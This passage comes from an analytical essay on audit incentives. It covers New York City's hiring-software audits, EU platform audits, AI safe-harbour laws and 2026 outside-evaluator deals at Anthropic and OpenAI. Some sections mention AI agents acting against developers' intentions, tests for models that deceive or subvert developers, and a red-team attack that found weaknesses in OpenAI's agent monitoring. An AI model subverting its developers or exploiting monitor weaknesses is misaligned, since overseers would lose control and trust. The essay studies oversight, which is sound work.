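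The published results offer weaker support. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many hiring tools, perhaps most, would fall below that. We would expect this if employers hid bad results. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later gathered 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

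These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a typical audit reports around 20 ratios. If 9 in 386 ratios were low and these were spread randomly across audits, about 38% of audits would contain at least one. Still, many organisations evidently published figures that a cautious lawyer might have advised them not to publish.

Employers' silence therefore counts against the claim that fear of blame always makes people buy audits. It fits the view that they choose whatever protects them best, which in New York often meant buying no audit or buying one they did not publish. This is known to be true of only some employers, since most of the silent ones may have had nothing to report.

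The law places no duty on vendors, yet 5 of the first 19 reports that researchers found came from them. A vendor gains customers by showing a good audit, while an applicant is likely to sue the employer who uses the software rather than the vendor.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, whose office reviews the work of public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

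Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. Employers that published an audit were therefore more likely to attract the city's attention than those that didn't.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources, and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Job applicants can rarely tell whether an employer's software falls under the law, so complaints are a poor way to find employers who wrongly consider themselves exempt.

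Both accounts of the Comptroller's review come from firms that sell help with compliance. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, one of the busiest auditors under the law, and DLA Piper is a law firm. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, as companies do with investigations of cyberattacks.

### What the published audits could detect

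Three firms wrote more than half of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, some of which covered several audits. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law lets auditors decide how to gain access to the software, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but also said that they would never do so.

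Missing data were a more common problem than dishonest selection. In 83% of the audits, the auditor left some applicants out of the ratios because their race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case where all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

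A few audits could hardly have found bias. When an employer has too few real applicants, the law lets the auditor use test data and does not specify how to produce them. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores should be nearly equal for every large group, however biased the software is. Another auditor gave software a "pass" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed anything.

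Yet some clients did learn from the audits. One auditor in Groves and colleagues' study said that certain clients shared little data at first but gave full access once early results suggested a problem. A client who wanted only a clean report would have restricted access instead. Another auditor described clients going through denial and despair before they accepted the findings. Some auditors found that the law gave them a chance to improve clients' record-keeping and use of AI more generally, and that this work paid better than the audit itself, which gives these auditors a reason to speak well of the law.

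### Yearly audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives auditors a much harder task. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites it and New York's law as examples of legislators turning to independent audits. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover many duties besides those related to AI, but the auditor must check how a platform assesses and reduces the risks from the algorithms that recommend content.

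The platform chooses the auditor, subject to stricter rules than New York's. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Its opinion on the platform's compliance is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform must publish the report, apart from confidential material, and explain why it declines to follow any recommendation.

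The first reports appeared in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the audits. EY audited Google, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting. The foundation that runs Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which had also written a fifth of the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

Many of these reports reached a negative overall opinion, usually after the auditor had passed the platform on most of its individual duties. Under the European Commission's rules, a single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative. Audit reports in Gujarat before its reform were much more lenient. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Commission reads the reports. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and would notice if an auditor had missed an obvious failure. A negative opinion may also embarrass a platform less when its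 competitors have one too.

The auditors limited what they vouched for. They aimed at "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. Where the Act uses open-ended words such as "timely", they often tested the platform against a benchmark the platform had supplied. EY also declined to judge some of Facebook's and Instagram's duties because the Commission was already investigating them. This was prudent, but the Commission would eventually reach its own decision on those duties, and comparing it with EY's conclusions would have been the best check on EY's judgement.

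Legal scholars doubted the quality of these audits from the start. In 2021, before the Act passed, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that auditors might become captive to a handful of very rich clients, the danger that DeAngelo's theory implies for firms with few customers. In 2024 Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann predicted that the big accounting firms' standard methods and tight timetables would crowd out the more ambitious tests that academics had developed. Both papers were forecasts. Somebody would have to test the same platforms independently, as the engineering colleges re-measured Gujarat's factories, to find out how many serious problems the auditors miss.

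### Laws that give credit for an audit or a standard

A safe harbour is a legal rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet a condition, such as passing an audit. The strongest form is full immunity. A weaker form is a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, under which a court assumes the company was careful unless the other side proves otherwise. New York City's law includes neither full immunity nor this presumption.

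American states offered legal protection to companies that followed recognised standards for computer security before they applied the idea to AI. A 2018 Ohio law gives a company a defence against claims that its poor security led to a data breach, if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard. The company doesn't need a certificate, but it has to prove in court that its programme reasonably conformed.

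| Law or bill | Protection | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Data Protection Act | Defence against negligence claims after a data breach | A security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised standard | In force since 2018 |
| Colorado AI Act | Presumption of reasonable care in cases brought by the state's attorney general | Compliance with the Act's own duties, such as assessing a system's impact | Passed in 2024. Lawmakers postponed its start to June 2026 while they worked on a replacement |
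| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Defence in cases brought by the attorney general | The company discovers the violation itself, for example through adversarial testing | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 813, 2025 version | Presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or damage to property | A private body approved by the state had certified the AI system at the time of the injury | Stalled in a Senate committee in 2025 |
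| Anthropic's draft federal bill | No reported cut in liability for passing an evaluation, but limits on when the government can block a model | Evaluators check the company and its models periodically | Draft that Anthropic promised to revise in October 2026 |

SB 813 comes closest to the strongly protected hospital in the worked example. The developer would have chosen among private certifiers and received the same presumption from a strict one as from a lenient one. The attorney general would have approved the certifiers and could have withdrawn approval, which would have restrained the worst of them. An injured person could still have tried to prove that the developer was careless despite the certificate, but would have needed evidence about how the developer had tested its system, and the developer would have held most of it.

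In the worked example, the threat of a lawsuit made the hospital reluctant to look for flaws. The Texas law gives companies a reason to look, because a company that finds its own violation by testing gains a defence. Colorado's Act contains a similar defence for companies that find and cure a violation and follow a recognised framework for managing risk. Both defences apply only when the attorney general brings a case, so neither would help a hospital whose patient sued it for negligence after a missed stroke.

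Under these rules, protection depends on whether a certificate exists, whether a company followed a process, or whether it found something, not on the auditor's record of accuracy.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that independent evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and periodically evaluate AI companies and their most advanced models. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

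The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws.

These provisions would protect AI companies from government action whatever the evaluators concluded, so they are not a safe harbour in the usual sense. A company could still benefit from a weak evaluation. If the evaluator missed a serious risk, the government would find it harder to show that the model met the threshold for blocking it. Banning fees that depend on the result removes the crudest incentive for leniency, but a strict evaluator might still lose the next contract if companies can choose who evaluates them.

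In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's spokesperson described the proposals as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

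### Audit duties that lawmakers dropped

California and New York both considered requiring yearly audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. California's SB 1047 would have required them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later, he signed a milder law, SB 53. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The law instead requires large developers to publish their safety policies and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also began as a bill requiring yearly audits, but the final law does not require them.

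The dropped clauses offered AI companies no presumption of reasonable care in return for an audit. Like New York City's employers, the companies would have paid for an audit that might be used against them. If they had seen these audits as cheap protection from blame, they should have lobbied to keep them. They might have taken a different position on an audit that came with legal credit.

This history is poor evidence about motives, though, because legislators were bargaining over many clauses at once, and some supporters of strict rules for AI companies doubted that there were enough competent auditors. A better comparison would need two otherwise similar bills, only one of which offered credit for an audit, and a record of what each company told legislators about both.

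### What regulators gain

A regulator may require private audits because it lacks the staff or skill to do them itself. New York City assigned enforcement of Local Law 144 to its consumer protection department, and several people Groves and colleagues interviewed doubted that the department was equipped for it. The city also had a legal reason to make employers responsible for getting the audits, since it has little power over software companies based elsewhere.

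How a regulator uses audits is better evidence of its motive than the reasons it gives for requiring them. New York City does not require employers to send their audits to the department, and the department keeps no public collection of them. The Comptroller found that the department had rarely consulted the city's technology office, whose experts could have helped it judge the audits. These choices would be surprising if the regulator wanted to learn how biased hiring software is.

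The division of labour also leaves nobody clearly responsible for the answer. The consumer protection department checks that an audit exists and refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The auditor calculates the ratios, and the employer decides what to do about them. Hood would call this an agency strategy for spreading blame. But a department with too little money and too many laws to enforce would behave much the same way, and the Comptroller's review is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

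The European Commission has treated its audits more as a source of information than as protection from blame. It opened its own investigations into several audited platforms, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading account badges, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. A regulator that mainly wanted protection would have less reason to investigate the same companies again, because if it found a violation, people could ask why the audits had not settled the matter.

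A scandal over breast implants shows how blame can move to a private certifier. Under EU rules, medical device manufacturers hire private certifiers. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified the quality system of the French manufacturer PIP, which was secretly filling implants with industrial silicone. When the fraud came to light in 2010, PIP collapsed, and thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland. The company replied that PIP had deceived it and that its job had not included testing the implants. In 2021 a Paris appeal court ruled that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

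The certifier became the main target partly because PIP had no money left, the situation Wallace's insurance explanation describes. Nothing in the case shows that European lawmakers set up private certification to escape blame, and they did not escape it entirely. The EU rewrote its medical device rules in 2017, made unannounced inspections compulsory and placed the certifiers under closer public supervision.

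## Evaluators chosen by leading AI companies in 2026

California and New York both dropped plans to require yearly audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. In 2026, several of these companies gave outside evaluators access anyway. No statute specified who the evaluators would be, what they could see or what they could publish, so the terms are better evidence of what the companies wanted than the terms of a legally required audit would be. They are still imperfect evidence because the companies were under political pressure and had to consider trade secrets and security as well as blame.

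### From a summer of incidents to a December deadline

By September 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, had repeatedly done things their developers did not intend. One incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Cotra (2026) mentions in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to make it safer.

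The US Senate took written testimony on that incident from Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley. METR tests the most advanced AI agents and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. According to *Updates*, its list of publications, METR had also set out in July how outsiders could investigate such incidents, what access they would need and how they should share the results.

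In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised in an essay that his company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees. Amodei wanted them to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 12 September Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same pledge for his company.

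On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that included a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that the six companies and a government task force settled in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

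The timing doesn't show whether the companies wanted information about the danger or protection from blame, because the summer's incidents made AI seem more dangerous and also exposed the companies to more blame.

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's assessments of its own risks since October 2025. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. These companies agreed to the scrutiny before the summer's incidents and the White House's requests, so fear of blame for a recent failure can't fully explain why they agreed. Some of them may still have hoped to impress customers or head off stricter rules.

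### What the accord leaves open

A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with almost anyone. Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published list of deadlines also leaves out who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, whether the results will be public, and what a company must do if they are bad.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for its safety controls. An auditor who started work on 1 January might therefore have few stated criteria to check against. It could still usefully check whether the company had followed its own published safety policy, but violations would be hard to identify if the policy were vague.

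Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks the discussion of auditing assumes more than the science can yet support. AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and a good test score may only mean that the company trained the model to pass the test. On this view, most of what evaluators can do at leading AI companies is safety evaluation, and calling it an audit overstates it. This matters for blame protection because a newspaper or a court may trust an "auditor" more than the work justifies.

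### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty would attack new models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

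Anthropic funds the evaluation directly. Accenture is also a large customer. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no other organisation has a bigger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator, but that neither existed yet. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

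A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what the company looks for in an evaluator. One requirement was independence, which meant not owning shares in the company under evaluation or depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture's position is hard to reconcile with this requirement. The evaluation fee may not be much of a problem, since Accenture has many other clients and, on DeAngelo's argument, would risk a valuable reputation by covering up for one of them. It may matter more that Accenture is also Anthropic's customer. Its staff use Claude Code, and it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that delayed or restricted Anthropic's models could cost Accenture a lot of money outside the evaluation contract.

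The European rules for auditing large platforms might not cover this conflict. They exclude auditors that have recently sold related services to the platform, but here the evaluator is the buyer.

Anthropic also wrote that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that the safety of its models remained its own responsibility. A company that wanted somebody else to take the blame would have no reason to volunteer this, and could find the sentence quoted against it in court. But Anthropic cannot control how other people assign blame. In the Zurich experiment, recipients took fewer points away from a chooser who had delegated, even though everybody could see that the chooser could have split the points fairly.

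### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

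METR does not charge for this work. It relies on donations, and it refuses any made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. AI companies let METR use their models for free, which it discloses. This access is valuable because heavy use of the best models is expensive.

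The pressure DeAngelo described is weaker for an evaluator that takes no fee, but METR still needs AI companies to give it access. Without that access, METR could test only what the public can use, and it could not produce the reports that distinguish it from other research groups. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the access. METR therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies, though donors who pay for candour give it a reason to risk a dispute.

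Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would let a second evaluator check the first one's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

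### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo specialises in testing whether AI models deceive their developers. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them. Mowshowitz (2026) approves of all four choices in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

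Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give its models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

These questions are demanding. A company that wanted certification without real scrutiny could have asked Apollo to check only that its safety policy had the right headings.

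METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. A company seeking protection from blame would want to set the scope of an evaluation. But a company worried about misbehaviour could also sensibly start with its largest run, and a company that wanted to find little could have picked a smaller, older run. The choice would look more suspicious if later assessments kept avoiding a system that other evidence showed to be troublesome.

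| Arrangement | What the evaluator does | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Attacks models, assesses their behaviour and tests safeguards, with employee-like access | No reporting standard existed when the partnership began |
| Anthropic and METR | Assesses risks, with employee-like access for six people | Its conclusions, without a veto. Anthropic can remove certain sensitive information |
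| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Tests four claims about subversion, using selected models, training data and records | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Studies the inside of models to monitor and correct training | Some of what it learns. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

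Apollo also agreed not to publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but an employee who knows about a problem and cannot point Apollo to a document may have no way to get the problem into the report.

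The rule could discourage employees from talking to Apollo. If OpenAI has to confirm what they say before Apollo can publish it, the company may find out that somebody has been talking, and in a small team it could guess who. An evaluator could reduce the risk by asking for documents that several people might have mentioned. OpenAI could also promise not to try to trace such remarks, which would help if staff believed it.

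As Mowshowitz remarks, Goodfire's work looks more like ordinary contract research. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. It is awkward for a firm to judge a client publicly when that client may want to buy it, but this matters less when the main purpose of the work is to help OpenAI's researchers correct their own models. Of the four arrangements, Goodfire's is the easiest to explain as an effort to learn, and it would give OpenAI the least to show a court.

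Mowshowitz's main complaint is that the November agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI gives assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, which is narrower than employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way of meeting the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable and others criticised the restrictions on access.

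OpenAI argues that the question under study should determine what access an evaluator gets. Security is a reason to limit access, because each extra person with access to a company's most valuable files adds a way for those files to leak. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though it believed that no sensitive information was exposed. But an evaluator who sees only what OpenAI considers relevant to an agreed question is unlikely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

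### Evaluators who can report but not stop a launch

Under the terms described so far, an evaluator can only tell people what it found, and cannot halt training or block a release.

This weakens the argument that companies which choose METR and Apollo must want to know about their faults because both evaluators have a record of finding them. In the worked example, a hospital that could ignore an audit's findings without anyone learning of them had no reason to object to an excellent auditor. A company in that position could hire the best evaluator, gain credit for doing so and change nothing.

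Appointing METR is risky for Anthropic because METR has the right to publish its findings. Once a serious finding is public, customers, regulators and future plaintiffs can ask what the company did about it. The terms on publication are therefore better evidence of a company's motive than the quality of the evaluator, and how the company used those terms is even stronger evidence.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the risk from AI systems that automate AI research. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

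A company interested only in protection would have preferred the critical version to disappear. But rewriting a report costs little compared with retraining a model or postponing a launch. The repair cost, in the terms of the worked example, was therefore low, and any buyer will tolerate a strict auditor when repairs are cheap. A better test would be a finding that required Anthropic to hold back a product it was ready to sell.

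### A harsh verdict that Anthropic could have vetoed

METR published its harshest judgement of Anthropic on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July, but mainly because those models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

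They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider can learn this sort of thing only from private access, and a company worried about blame would want to keep it quiet.

METR had agreed to this review before the October announcement, on older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any part of the review. Anthropic did neither. After hearing from the company, Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes, such as clearer wording, and did not alter their conclusions.

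Anthropic had a contractual right to suppress an embarrassing verdict but let METR publish it. This is the best single piece of evidence in these arrangements against the idea that companies want only protection from blame, but it is limited. Suppressing a well-known evaluator's review three weeks after the White House accord would have been embarrassing if the news had leaked. Outsiders also cannot count the reviews that companies vetoed, because those reviews do not appear on anyone's list of publications. A proper test of the prediction about disclosure would require a register of every evaluation that began and how each one ended.

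Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. They could judge whether the company's argument was coherent but could not check the accuracy of the records behind it.

### A finding without most of its evidence

Two weeks later METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove evidence from the study but could not block its conclusions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the study from 12 August, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. That is roughly six months of one person's time. Apollo's team of six will put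 in about four times as much at OpenAI if all its members work full time.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate from Anthropic's main index of test scores was 1.9 times, but different ways of analysing those scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers reduced the 1.9 estimate to 1.4.

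The range is wide, but readers cannot see most of the evidence that led METR to settle on two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

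METR had secured one safeguard, permission to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to remove material and whether the conclusions depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing. This is much better than the cyberattack investigations that Schwarcz and colleagues studied, where lawyers often made sure that no report existed.

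It is unclear whether these redactions are a sign of blame avoidance. The company's explanation is plausible, because evidence about how AI speeds up AI research could help a rival do the same. Anthropic also let the main conclusion through, which suggests it was not trying to hide bad news. But the conclusion may not have been entirely bad news for the company, because learning that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before could please investors even if it alarmed regulators.

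METR's earlier reviews show that some redactions remove little of value to readers. In its March review of another Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) listed five redactions, four labelled as protection of intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought that publishing the missing passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. In November, by contrast, Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful. The subject had also changed, from sabotage by models to the company's research methods, so the heavier redaction does not prove that Anthropic had become more defensive.

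Liam Byrne, who chairs the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask why it had made the redactions. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the material was too commercially sensitive to give to the committee. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing, but did not offer to let the committee read the material in confidence. Commercial secrecy explains a refusal to publish the evidence better than it explains a refusal to let legislators, who are not competitors, read it in confidence, though a document is more likely to leak once several politicians have read it.

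The effect on the public is the same whatever the motive. Other experts cannot repeat METR's analysis, so they have to trust its judgement. An Associated Press report, carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), attributed the result to "an independent monitoring group", a description that encourages that trust. If a future report with most of its evidence removed reached a reassuring conclusion, Anthropic would benefit from the same trust.

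### What a private reading added

On the same day, METR published a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, both of which METR had seen. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's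 leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The numerical gap is tiny, but it matters because the public sentence sounded definite about which side of a threshold the company was on, and the private text did not. A lawyer drafting public documents to limit blame would be inclined to write the definite version, but so might an engineer summarising a long discussion in one line. Anthropic's private belief that its estimate was probably too high also gives the public wording some support. The evaluator corrected the impression, and Anthropic evidently did not use its redaction rights to prevent this.

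### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

Within days of Amodei's pledge, Gyges (2026) published the most hostile assessment of his plan, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take away.

On METR's independence, Gyges quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but they can't know by how much. But most of the few people who know how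 to evaluate the most advanced models have worked near the companies that build them, so a rule as strict as the one for accountants might leave nobody competent to do the job.

METR's social ties to Anthropic did not prevent it from saying publicly that the company's case for safety was far from adequate. The ties might still affect which questions METR asks or how readily it gives Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, and a reader of the finished review could not detect this.

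Gyges's point about staffing has some force. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff apart from its leaders. Six people at Anthropic would be roughly a quarter of that number, and METR has agreed to work at OpenAI as well. Anthropic and Accenture should spend far more on evaluation capacity each year than METR can. If each company invests its $1 billion evenly over five years, they will spend $400 million a year between them, while METR raised $71 million for all its projects. The paid evaluator will therefore be able to examine much more than the unpaid one, though the money does not make it independent.

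The strongest argument is about power. A bank supervisor is there by law and can stay even if the bank dislikes the latest report, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Gyges finds the suggestion that embedding METR would meaningfully check Anthropic suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR a month after Gyges wrote. The terms give Anthropic no veto over publication, which answers part of the criticism, but not the part about power, since Anthropic could still end the arrangement. Amodei had described embedded evaluators as a step every leading company should take and a way to verify promises to slow down, not as a replacement for regulation. Gyges also offers too little evidence for the accusation of bad faith. A company that hoped to use METR to deflect blame could have kept its veto and asked for a lower-profile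 study than one of its most sensitive research.

Mowshowitz is milder about OpenAI. He thinks people should be glad that the company chose credible evaluators when nobody forced it to, but should keep pointing out that it promised more. The accord put some pressure on OpenAI, but it called only for an external auditor, and OpenAI could have complied by choosing a less demanding one.

### Keeping the critic

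Companies that shop for lenient auditors drop the strict ones. Anthropic kept METR after the critical review in May, and by October it had given METR more access and given up its veto. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several previously unknown weaknesses, and within a month OpenAI had chosen METR for further work. Both companies behaved very differently from factories in Gujarat that were free to choose their auditors.

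METR is also the conventional choice. It has worked with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so an executive who chooses it is doing what the company's competitors have done, as the theory predicts a manager worried about blame would. The executive may instead think METR is the best, and with so few qualified evaluators, good judgement and imitation lead to the same choice. Either way, a blind spot in METR's methods could affect several companies at once, so clean reports for all five would be less reassuring than they seemed.

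Nobody has published a detection rate for any of these evaluators. METR's discoveries at OpenAI show that it can find faults and will report them, but not what share it misses. Accenture does not yet have a comparable public record as an embedded evaluator. A company could compare their detection rates by planting the same hidden faults for both and publishing how many each one caught. If it then shifted work to the evaluator that had caught fewer, it would probably not be doing so to learn about its faults.

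## How to design an audit market that rewards accuracy

Buyers will probably keep wanting protection from blame, and that doesn't have to change. If an audit gave protection only when it was accurate, even a buyer who cared only about lawsuits would look for an auditor who finds faults. But courts, regulators and the public can rarely tell which audits are accurate.

### Protection that grows with the detection rate

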